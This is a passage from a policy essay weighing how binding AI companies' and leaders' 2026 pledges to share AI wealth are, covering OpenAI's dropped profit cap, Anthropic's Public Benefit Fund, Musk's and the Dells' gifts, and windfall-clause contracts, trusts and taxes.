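If OpenAI turns out to be merely a very successful company, the foundation is much better off with the shares than under the cap. It can also use them sooner, because under the cap it had to wait until investors had received their maximum returns. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives".

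If OpenAI succeeds on the scale that its leaders forecast, the foundation loses most of what it had been promised. This matters even if such success is unlikely. If the $10 trillion outcome has a probability of 10% and the $500 billion outcome 90%, the cap is worth $900 billion on average and the shares $377 billion. The warrant would narrow the gap, but it would have to raise the foundation's holding from 26% to 90% to match the cap in the last row.

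Leaders who call for redistribution say that AI may produce wealth on a scale the world has never seen, and that the owners shouldn't keep it all. The cap would have paid the nonprofit most in exactly that case. OpenAI exchanged it for a claim that is worth more in ordinary cases, when redistribution is less urgent, and this is the main point for judging sincerity. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the value transferred away from the nonprofit in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

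"Theft" is too strong. The nonprofit's old claim was uncertain and would have been paid last, and the investors gave something up too. According to The Decoder, Microsoft had reportedly been entitled to about 49% of OpenAI's profits, and it accepted a 27% stake. But if we take OpenAI's own forecasts seriously, I think the public's claim did shrink in return for becoming more secure, because the nonprofit now has shares instead of a distant right that its own company could renegotiate.

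A richer foundation also doesn't mean a payment to everyone. The foundation first committed $25 billion, a little under a fifth of its stake at closing, to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. Those may be excellent uses of the money, but they don't provide an income to people who have lost their jobs.

### The attorneys general and Elon Musk

Outsiders did win a concession from OpenAI, whose first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether. The plan needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

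After the two offices pressed it, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. Their main conditions were these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board.

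The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) adds a right to 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. OpenAI can't cancel it without California's consent. But the agreement has a gap, because the nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares that its board may decide to give up.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, when it fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days and most of the directors who had removed him left. When the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so in most disputes they would be overruling themselves.

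The conditions are almost entirely about control and safety. California accepted the deal on the understanding that it was financially fair to the nonprofit, and Delaware hired its own financial adviser, but neither required OpenAI to pay the public any particular share of its profits. The attorneys general defended the charity's control and assets, as the law required, but nobody was responsible for defending the cap.

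Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the original mission. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland found that he had missed the deadline for suing. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, PBS reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

Fortune (2026) noted that the jury decided only that Musk had sued after the three years the law allowed. It didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promise, so his defeat doesn't vindicate the company. Musk also runs a rival AI company, so he wasn't a neutral defender of the public interest. The verdict suggests that donors who want to enforce a charitable promise have to act quickly, but OpenAI's drift from its original form took most of a decade.

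### Computing power and pauses

AI companies have also dropped safety promises. Some of the same leaders made them, and keeping them would have cost their companies a lot, though they didn't involve giving money to the public.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left less than a year later. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024 and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research.

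That could be a sensible way to organize research, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could check the promise, because they couldn't tell which computing counted as alignment work. The promise was also weaker than the headline, since it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in the summer of 2023, which probably isn't what most people who remembered "20%" had in mind. If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 units of computing power and then grows to 1,000 units, the 20 are only 2% of the total.

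Anthropic's case is different because it announced the change itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones went on, the world might end up less safe. It replaced the commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports, and separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do.

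The argument is serious, and a company that explains a reversal in public has behaved better than one that lets a promise lapse. But Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that its rivals might not pause, and the promise was valuable because it didn't depend on them. Anthropic gave up the promise as its models were approaching the point where it might have had to act on it, and OpenAI gave up its cap at a similar stage.

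An AI company could use the same reasoning to back out of redistribution. It could say that handing over its shares while rivals keep theirs would only make it harder to raise money and let less generous companies win. A tax on every developer avoids this problem, so a company that cites its rivals when it withdraws a voluntary promise should support a compulsory measure more than it did before.

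### Which promises lasted

Competition helps explain why Buffett kept to his schedule when the AI companies didn't keep to theirs. No rival gained when he gave away his shares, and Berkshire could carry on as before. A founder's promise to give away personal wealth has the same advantage over a company's promise to restrain itself, but the founder can put off giving for the rest of their life.

Property was safest once it had changed hands. Feeney couldn't take back what he had put in his foundation, and Buffett couldn't take back the shares he had already given. OpenAI's investors couldn't simply remove the nonprofit from the company, because the nonprofit held rights that two attorneys general had a duty to protect. When nothing had been handed over yet, whoever made the promise usually cited changed circumstances as a reason not to keep it.

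It also mattered whether anyone could tell that a promise had been broken. Buffett would have had to explain missing a year's gift. A chief executive who has promised to "deliver value" to communities will never have to explain breaking that promise, and OpenAI could always argue about what counted as alignment work. But precision wasn't enough, since OpenAI dropped its profit cap, which was precise.

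People remember broken promises better than kept ones, so we can't judge from three well-known reversals how often AI companies keep their word. Altman's study of basic income, for instance, did take place, though late. Only the Giving Pledge has anything like a proper count of kept promises, at 8 out of 22, or a little over a third. That is a rough but reasonable starting point for estimating how likely a rich person is to keep an unenforceable promise to give away half or more of their wealth. Some signers, like Feeney, had done most of their giving before they signed, so the rate was lower among those who still had most of it to do.

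## How binding the share pledges of 2026 are

The AI leaders who offered shares in 2026 can mostly still back out, whereas Buffett and Feeney couldn't take back what they had already given. Anthropic has moved shares into a fund, but it owns that fund. OpenAI has discussed a stake with the government but hasn't agreed on one, and Musk's gift isn't due until 2027.

The table compares these offers with an earlier one that did not come from an AI developer. In December 2025, Michael Dell, founder of the computer maker Dell, and his wife Susan promised $6.25 billion for children's investment accounts.

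| Offer | Who controls it now | What must happen before the public gets anything | Can the giver still back out? | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board | The board decides to give | Yes | Undecided; perhaps nonprofits or particular groups of people |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge of 80% | Each co-founder | Each co-founder donates | No known penalty | Not stated |
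| Anthropic's employee match | Employees and Anthropic | An employee pledges shares and Anthropic matches them | Probably only for future matches | Not stated |
| OpenAI's stake of up to 5% | OpenAI | A deal with the government, and perhaps with rivals | Yes | The American public, through a fund |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | Musk | He hands them over in 2027 | Yes | Every child in America |
| The Dells' gift | The Dells, until they deposit the money | A child has an account | Not after the deposit | About 25 million children aged 10 and under |

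### What Anthropic announced and what it filed

Anthropic set out its plan on October 18, 2026, in *Investing in the public benefit*. It would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, and its board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic cited AI's effects on workers as one problem that might need such bold measures. It also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

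Eight days later Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company gives American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so companies tend to word it more carefully than a press release. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the two documents. (Token Runner is a website about AI, and it discloses that it is built with Anthropic's model, Claude.)

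By the time of the filing, Anthropic had put 846,840,960 shares into the fund. That was 5% of its "fully diluted" shares on June 30, a count that includes shares the company has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. The filing doesn't mention stockholder approval, and Token Runner couldn't confirm that a vote took place. Stockholders of a private company can approve a measure in writing without meeting, so they may well have given approval that way during those eight days.

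The promise about lobbying is also missing from the filing. A company can more easily drop a promise it made only in an announcement, though the omission doesn't mean that Anthropic has changed its mind. The promise covered only the fund's shares anyway, and left Anthropic free to lobby with its other money.

### Who decides what the fund gives

When Anthropic filed, it hadn't decided how the fund would be run. Until the board approves a structure, it decides what the fund gives and to whom, and it may sell the shares. In October the company promised details "in the coming months".

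The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, so most of the directors, who decide when to give shares away, owe their seats to people who wouldn't lose money by it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust is much use for AI safety but thinks it looks like a good governance body, which is closer to what the fund needs. He also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and many of them own shares that would lose value if the fund gave its shares away.

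Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. People who might benefit from the fund, such as laid-off workers, couldn't take Anthropic to court for leaving it untouched, and stockholders would rarely have a financial reason to.

Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company (LLC) rather than a charity so it could give in more ways. That is reasonable if the aim is to help displaced workers, because American charities can't simply pay cash to people who aren't poor or otherwise in need. But it also removes some protection. A charity answers to a state attorney general, as OpenAI's foundation had to in 2025, and a private foundation must pay out about 5% of its assets each year. An LLC has neither obligation, and a parent company can ordinarily take back what it put into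 an LLC it wholly owns.

### Why the fund costs the other owners nothing yet

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and investors own all 100 of its shares, worth $10 each. The company issues 5 new shares to a subsidiary it wholly owns. The investors now hold 100 of 105 shares, or about 95%, but they also own the other 5 through the company. They still have a claim on the whole $1,000, and each of their shares is still worth $10.

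Now suppose the subsidiary gives its 5 shares to a charity. The same $1,000 is then split among 105 outside shares, so each is worth about $9.52. The gift transfers about $48 from the investors to the charity. Until the subsidiary gives the shares away, the company has only set them aside.

According to Token Runner, Anthropic's filing treats the fund's shares as legally outstanding but not outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them. Anthropic's other owners would have been in the same position if it had waited to issue the shares until it wanted to make a gift.

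The public doesn't necessarily gain when the fund sells shares, either. If the fund kept the cash, Anthropic would have raised money, as in any other share sale. For the public to gain, someone outside the company has to receive the shares or the cash.

Investors may already have allowed for some of the cost. People who bought shares in November could read about the fund first, and they would have offered slightly less if they expected the board to give its shares away. But if the board never gave anything, the price would recover and the owners would have lost nothing.

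The fund is therefore not yet a sunk cost, and only the embarrassment of abandoning it would hold Anthropic to its pledge. Anthropic wrote that it was "committing" the shares, and ABC News used the same verb in its headline, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), but "set aside" would have been more accurate.

There are good reasons not to empty the fund quickly, though. It holds three-quarters as many shares as the public bought in the company's record stock offering, and if everyone who received them sold at once, the price would fall. The fund is also less than two months old, so it can't fairly be faulted for having no record of giving.

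### The share price and the extra 2%

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed the next day. Two days before trading began, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had estimated a price of $70 to $78. The final price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Zinner gives a closing price of $88.91 on November 20.

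At $83 a share, the fund's holding is worth about $70 billion. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, put it at $48 billion in October, which is 5% of the $965 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in May. The fund's stake has since fallen to roughly 4.6%, because Anthropic created about 1.4 billion new shares for the offering and for a private sale to suppliers and other technology companies. The new shares didn't reduce the value of the fund's holding, because the buyers paid cash for them.

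The offering price also sets the baseline for any additions. Each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, the board may add up to 2% of the company's shares. The price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its average over the ten days before the addition must also be above the milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, and the board could not add shares before about April 2027. In October Anthropic had spoken of a rise in the company's value, but the filing uses the share price, which is a stricter test because a company can become more valuable by selling new shares without its share price rising.

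The next table shows what the fund could hold at each milestone if Anthropic issued no other shares.

| Share price | Value of the fund if the board adds nothing | Value of the fund if the board adds the full 2% each time | Fund's stake with the full additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offering price) | $70 billion | $70 billion | 4.6% |
| $124.50 | $105 billion | $151 billion | 6.5% |
| $186.75 | $158 billion | $297 billion | 8.3% |
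| $280.13 | $237 billion | $552 billion | 10.1% |

Token Runner estimates, using a simpler calculation, that the stake could grow to roughly 7%, 9% and 11%. The figures here are lower because they start from 4.6% and account for how each addition dilutes the shares already in the fund.

One merit of the additions is that they would increase the fund's share of Anthropic as the company grows more valuable, which is when there is most to redistribute. OpenAI did the reverse when it gave up its profit cap. The other owners could easily afford the additions. Someone with $100 of Anthropic stock would have $150 after a 50% rise, and about $147 after the board made the 2% addition.

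But the board doesn't have to add anything. Anthropic compares the plan to the growing stock awards that technology companies often promise their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public benefit instead. An executive who meets the target for such an award gets the shares, but the public gets nothing unless Anthropic's board decides to put more shares in the fund and then decides to give them away.

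### The co-founders' pledge and the employee match

Anthropic also announced that roughly 20% of its shares would be "dedicated to the public good". Token Runner points out that the new fund accounts for only 5% of the company, and that the rest comes from existing pledges by the co-founders and a program for employees. Anthropic didn't say how much the pledges and the program would each contribute. At the offering price, the full 20% would be worth about $280 billion, of which they would have to supply about $210 billion. Most of the headline figure therefore depends on individuals keeping their promises and on the company matching some of them.

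When they founded Anthropic, the seven co-founders pledged to donate 80% of their shares in the company. Fortune (2026) describes the promise as 80% of their wealth. The two amounts are nearly the same while most of their wealth is Anthropic stock, but they could diverge if the founders sell shares and invest elsewhere. Anthropic's sentence about the pledge gives no deadline, recipient or penalty, so the pledge looks much like the Giving Pledge with a higher percentage. Most of the American signers of the Giving Pledge who have died did not fulfill it.

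The co-founders may do better than that. They made the pledge together, and the company has repeated it just before selling shares to the public, so each of them would find it awkward to back out alone. But they made it when their shares were worth very little, so promising 80% of their wealth was easier than giving it away will be.

The founders can keep the pledge in full without giving up control of the company. They jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on the profits, and giving away their ordinary shares doesn't affect it. The fund's shares have no vote. They would generally become voting shares once someone unconnected with Anthropic owned them, but the founders would still have a majority. If the founders go through with the pledge, it will be good evidence that they are willing to part with money, but not that they would share power.

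Under the employee program, about half of Anthropic's staff pledge some of their shares for donation, and the company matches them. The filing, as Token Runner quotes it, records $541 million of expenses for the program in 2025, about 4% of the company's operating expenses. American accounting rules generally require a company to expense a donation once it has made or unconditionally promised it. This suggests that the match has already cost Anthropic something, whereas moving $70 billion of its shares to its own subsidiary has not.

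Whether a share pledge counts as redistribution depends on where the shares go. A donation to medical research or AI safety may do a lot of good, but it doesn't replace lost wages.

### OpenAI's proposed stake

OpenAI's offer is the least definite. The company reportedly discussed giving the US government a stake of up to 5%, which would be separate from the 26% that its foundation holds. OpenAI hasn't published any terms, so it isn't clear whether the government could sell the shares or whether citizens would ever receive a payment from them.

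It is also unclear how firmly Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share. OpenAI could go first if he only hoped for this, but if he made it a condition, the gift depends on companies he doesn't control. If four rivals each had a 70% chance of agreeing and decided independently, all four would agree only 24% of the time. A president who wanted the deal could improve those odds by pressing all of them at once. But the condition would also let OpenAI support the idea for years and blame its rivals when nothing happened.

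Anthropic has made such a deal harder by choosing its own fund. It could argue that it has already set aside 5%, and OpenAI could reply that shares in a company's own subsidiary shouldn't count as a contribution to the public.

Nobody had announced a deal by early December 2026. OpenAI can't be accused of breaking a promise here, because it hasn't made one.

### Musk's shares and the Dells' gift

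Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) reports that Musk made his offer shortly after Anthropic's announcement, and suggests that neither plan may be as generous as it looks. Musk promised one of his own SpaceX shares to every child in America in 2027. Pillai puts the cost at $10 billion. That is roughly $137 for each of the about 73 million Americans under 18.

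That would be about 1.2% of the $817 billion fortune that Sanders attributed to him earlier in the year. For a household with $200,000 in savings and property, the same proportion would be about $2,400. The 5% wealth tax that Musk has refused to back would take about four times as much from him in its first year.

To keep the promise, Musk would still have to decide which children qualify and on what date, and someone would have to hold the shares for them. The federal government's new investment accounts for children would be the obvious place, but they can't hold SpaceX shares unless Congress changes the law, which requires the money in them to go into funds that track a broad index of mostly American companies. The value of the gift could also change before Musk makes it, because SpaceX could split its shares, turning each one into several that are worth less.

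A child couldn't force Musk to keep his pledge either, because American courts generally don't enforce a promise to make a gift unless someone has reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result.

The Dells' gift is smaller in dollars but much more specific. It would put $250 into the federal account of each of about 25 million children aged 10 and under, in areas where the typical household earns less than $150,000 a year. These children were born too early for the $1,000 the government deposits for babies born from 2025 to 2028. Estimates at the time put Michael Dell's fortune at roughly $150 billion, so the couple promised about 4% of it, more than three times the proportion Musk offered.

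The Dells' promise wasn't legally binding when they made it, either. But they chose accounts that Congress had already created, with rules about who owns the money and how it is invested. The accounts could accept deposits from July 4, 2026, and once the $250 is in a child's account, the Dells can't take it back. Because the money is in an index fund, the child owns a small part of many companies and would lose little if SpaceX did badly, whereas a child given one SpaceX share could lose most of the gift.

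### How large the offers are

The next table converts each offer into dollars per person, assuming the giver hands over the whole amount at once. It uses Altman's figure of 250 million adults and Anthropic's value at the offering price. For comparison, the last two rows show what two compulsory proposals would take from Anthropic alone.

| Offer or proposal | Total value | Value per person |
|---|---|---|
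| The Dells' gift | $6.25 billion | $250 per eligible child |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | $10 billion | $137 per child |
| OpenAI's stake, at 5% | $42.6 billion | $170 per adult |
| Anthropic's fund | $70 billion | $281 per adult |
| Altman's 2021 levy, ten years of payments by Anthropic | $336 billion | $1,340 per adult |
| The Sanders bill, 50% of Anthropic | $750 billion | $3,000 per adult |

In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. The amounts are on that scale. The Gates Foundation's endowment was about $77 billion at the end of 2024, not much more than Anthropic's fund is worth. But the foundation gives away more than $8 billion a year, whereas Anthropic hasn't said how much its fund will give or when.

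Even $70 billion is very little as income for the whole country. An equal split would give each adult about nine days' worth of the $12,000 a year that basic income proposals often mention. A fund only for people who had lost their jobs could pay each of them $14,000 if there were 5 million.

The figure for Altman's levy assumes ten yearly transfers of 2.5%. After ten years, the part of the company still in its original owners' hands would be

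0.975^10 = 0.776

so the public would have received about 22%. That is nearly five times the stake that Anthropic has set aside, and the company would have no choice about it.

Anthropic's fund could eventually reach a similar percentage, but only if the board added the full 2% at ten milestones in a row and the share price rose about 58-fold, to nearly $4,800. Anthropic would then be worth more than $100 trillion, close to what the world now produces in a year.

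## What would make an endorsement costly and credible

The AI leaders who offered shares in 2026 left themselves free to back out. Their other options ranged from a signed public pledge, which nobody can enforce, to a law, which the tax authorities would enforce even if the leaders changed their minds.

### Pledges, lobbying positions and named bills

The AI Pledge for Humanity has more than 1,000 signers, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Andrew Yang, who ran for president on a promise of basic income. Signers promise "to invest meaningfully from any AI-related earnings" in efforts to create an AI dividend, support cash-transfer programs and champion universal basic income. The promise covers earnings from assets as well as work, so it would apply to a founder's shares. But the pledge doesn't define "meaningfully", set a deadline or name anyone to check compliance.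 A billionaire who gave $1,000 to a basic income pilot could claim to have kept the promise. If signers promised 1% of their AI earnings each year and published their gifts every January, critics could at least see who stopped giving.

A company that publishes its lobbying positions lets reporters, employees and investors compare them with its leader's speeches. They can embarrass the company over any mismatch, but they can't make it keep a position. The company can also publish only its popular positions, or let a trade association oppose what it says it supports. A useful list would cover every tax bill that the company or its trade associations discussed with Congress, including the ones they tried to stop.

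Support for a bill that taxes the speaker's own company is better evidence, and we can put a rough price on it:

expected yearly cost = the tax × the rise in the bill's chance of passing

A 3% revenue tax would take $1.8 billion a year from a company with $60 billion in annual revenue. If the company's support raises the bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, that support costs it $90 million a year on average. A leader can avoid this cost by endorsing only bills that have no chance of passing, or by praising a bill in public while the company's lobbyists weaken it in committee. No court would force a company to keep supporting a bill, so the best test is whether it still supports the bill when the vote is close.

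### The windfall clause

A contract is stronger than any of these because the other party can sue. The most detailed proposal for one is the windfall clause, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested, according to the forum entry *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea at the University of Oxford in *The Windfall Clause*. OpenAI helped fund their research.

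An AI company would sign a contract with a "distributor", an organization that would receive the money and use it for the public. Its payments would depend on its yearly profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested these rates as an illustration.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
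|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profits that fall within its bracket. In their worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It would owe:

- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion;
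- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is about $488 billion, a little under 10% of the company's profits.

The brackets are tied to world output because profits that look enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. The 1% bracket would give the company and the distributor practice while the sums were small, and early payments would make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

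The high threshold makes the clause poorly suited to anything short of an extreme windfall. The world now produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company could earn $1.2 trillion, or 1% of that, before it reached the 20% rate. A company that earned $300 billion would owe $1.8 billion.

The payment also depends on how many companies share the profits. If one company earned 4.5% of today's world output, it would owe about $851 billion. Five companies earning 0.9% each would owe $48 billion in total, though their combined profits would be the same and workers might have lost just as much. Signers could fix this by basing the rates on their combined profits, but each company would then owe more whenever its rivals did well.

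No large AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's abandoned profit cap was the nearest thing to one.

### What directors may give away

Directors' duties to shareholders limit corporate giving but don't prevent it, though a chief executive might claim they do. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows corporations to make charitable gifts, and its courts usually defer to directors who think a gift will help the company, for example by earning goodwill. The gift must be reasonable, and judges take some guidance from the federal limit on corporate charitable deductions, which is 10% of taxable income. In one case over donations to a museum, the parties' estimates of the gift ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income, and the court still found it reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck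 down a corporate gift.

A windfall clause could require a company to give away well over 10% of its profits. A company whose profits reached a tenth of world output would owe about 18% of them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 on. Discounted at 10% a year, that promise has an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Facebook had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, so paying him billions would have been absurd, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth.

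They add that shareholders would normally have only three years after the signing to challenge the clause, and that courts are reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent third party.

The argument that signing costs little is now harder to make. If a company now thinks it has a 20% chance of owing the same sum every year, starting in ten years, the same method gives an expected cost of about $340 billion. A leader who publicly forecasts a boom could hardly tell a judge that the promise was cheap. The higher expected cost would also make signing far better evidence of sincerity than in 2020, when even a company with no interest in sharing could have signed for the price of a large donation.

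Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom because, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, directors of a public benefit corporation can pursue its mission as well as profit. So neither company can convincingly say that the law forbids a large gift, though the law doesn't require one. Ordinary corporations can also give shares away. Before going public in 2004, Google said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and it followed through the next year. Founders who give away their own shares don't face the problem.

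### How a company could escape a contract

O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated several ways a company might avoid paying. It might move its profits to a subsidiary, so the clause should bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but companies can't lawfully pay dividends out of money they owe to someone else. If it sold its AI to a company that hasn't signed, they say the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would owe money on that instead.

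This answer works less well if the company sells an invention early. Suppose the invention has a one in ten chance of being worth $10 trillion. A fair price is $1 trillion, which at today's world output falls in the 1% bracket, so the seller would owe about $8.8 billion. The buyer would owe nothing, even if the invention succeeded.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student who examined the proposal under English law, raises a more basic difficulty. If a company broke the contract before it had earned any windfall, a judge might decide that the lost payments were too speculative to compensate, so the company could find it cheaper to break the contract than to keep it. A company that owes $488 billion but has a 50% chance of losing in court expects to lose only $244 billion by refusing to pay. To deter this, the contract would need a penalty of at least $488 billion on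 top of the debt. But English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest, and American courts have a similar rule. A contract with a penalty for default is therefore weaker than it sounds when the sums are very large.

The student, who shelved the project in 2023 and recommended getting a barrister's opinion, proposed three fixes for the contract. Both sides could choose experts in advance to estimate the damages, although the company would push for experts who doubted that AI would ever earn so much. The distributor could take on duties of its own, making the contract an exchange rather than a gift. And the company could promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something that money can't replace.

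O'Keefe and colleagues had also suggested paying in shares, for instance with bonds that turn into shares once profits pass the threshold. They also worried that a company this rich could overwhelm the distributor in court, so they proposed that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI the company might use to win the case.

American law enforces promises to charities more readily than other promises of gifts. Under the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American contract law, a promise to a charity is binding even if the charity hasn't yet acted on it, but California and New York still require the charity to have done so. A leader who names a charity and lets it start hiring in reliance on the promise is therefore more firmly bound than one who promises shares to "the public".

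The parties to a contract can also agree to end it. If the company chose the distributor's managers, those managers might release the company from the contract.

### Trusts, charters and laws

An irrevocable transfer to an independent trust avoids most of these problems, because the trust already owns the property and doesn't have to sue for it. If the trustees violate the trust's terms, the named beneficiaries can usually take them to court, and so can a state attorney general if the trust is charitable. The giver has already given up the property, but can keep some influence by picking friendly trustees, reserving a right to amend the terms, or letting the trust hold the shares for decades without paying anyone.

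Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shows how much the terms of a trust matter. It elects directors and doesn't give away money, but a company could use the same model for a trust that does. Morley and colleagues, who designed it as Anthropic's lawyers, explain that it serves a purpose instead of particular beneficiaries. Only the company and certain long-standing stockholders can enforce it, and a large enough majority of stockholders can amend it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders, but in a trust meant to give away the stockholders' money, it would let that majority back out. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a better arrangement, which the law professor Geoffrey Manne proposed for charities in general. The charity's charter would give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they neglected the charity's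 purpose.

A trust can give away only what it has received. A term in the company's charter, the founding document that sets out its shareholders' rights, could also cover future profits. Directors and shareholders can normally change a charter, and the public can't enforce it. The company could solve both problems by giving an outside body a special share that carries the right to block changes to the term and to sue if the company ignores it. The company could still escape the term by winning over the outside body, merging into a new company or moving its best business elsewhere, so the charter should also require the body's consent to mergers and large sales.

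A statute binds every company in the country, and the government can collect what each one owes. Congress could borrow the idea of windfall brackets. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests, as one possibility, an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP. Companies can still look for loopholes, move profits abroad or lobby for repeal.

The money may also be spent on something else. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends reserving the revenue by law for the people it is meant to help, as California did when it directed part of a tobacco tax to programs such as teaching schoolchildren not to smoke. A legislature could still give a retraining program $5 billion from an AI tax and cut its ordinary budget by the same amount, leaving the program with no additional money.

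Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank ways of sharing AI's wealth by how much control they give people over capital. From least to most, these are philanthropy, basic income, public wealth funds and shares that citizens own themselves. They think it may be too fatalistic to fear that governments will stop paying a basic income once they no longer need people's work, since rich countries already support many people who can't work, especially the elderly. But a later Congress would find it easier to cut a payment than to take back shares that people owned.

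### When rivals don't join

A company that binds itself alone may lose investors to rivals that can pay them more.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether companies would want to join a windfall clause, using a model in which companies racing to build powerful AI can go faster by neglecting safety. The paper suggests a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

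Suppose two companies each think a victory for the other would be 80% as bad as a disaster. The leader is ahead by 0.3 on the model's scale, and the chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by how bad losing is, so 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. Then suppose the winner must give half the prize to good causes, and both companies consider that use of the prize only 20% as bad as a disaster. The leader now fears losing less and takes more care, so the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 67.5%. If each company is equally likely to be the leader, its average payoff roughly doubles, from 0.23 to 0.47 on a scale where winning outright is worth 1.

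Purely selfish companies might therefore sign, which makes the clause more practical but weaker as evidence of sincerity. Bova and colleagues also found that companies would rarely want to withdraw during the race, after learning who was ahead. But their model assumes that the winner pays, and a company that has already won has a much stronger reason to back out than one still racing.

The result also depends on where the money goes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that if the winning company's management chooses the causes, its rivals may be even more afraid of losing, because chief executives often disagree about politics. It proposes that all the companies agree on the recipients beforehand.

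A pledge that takes effect only if rivals join can be an excuse, because if all of them must agree, a single holdout releases everyone. If four rivals each had an independent 70% chance of joining, requiring at least three instead of all four would raise the chance of a deal from 24% to 65%.

A leader who wanted the condition to be met would accept three out of four companies joining. They would name the rivals, set a deadline, publish a contract that the others could sign, and sign it first. Committing to a smaller payment even if nobody else joined would show that the leader wasn't counting on the others to refuse. The companies would need legal advice because agreements among competitors can draw scrutiny from antitrust regulators, although the Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint charitable efforts can be harmless.

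### When the world changes

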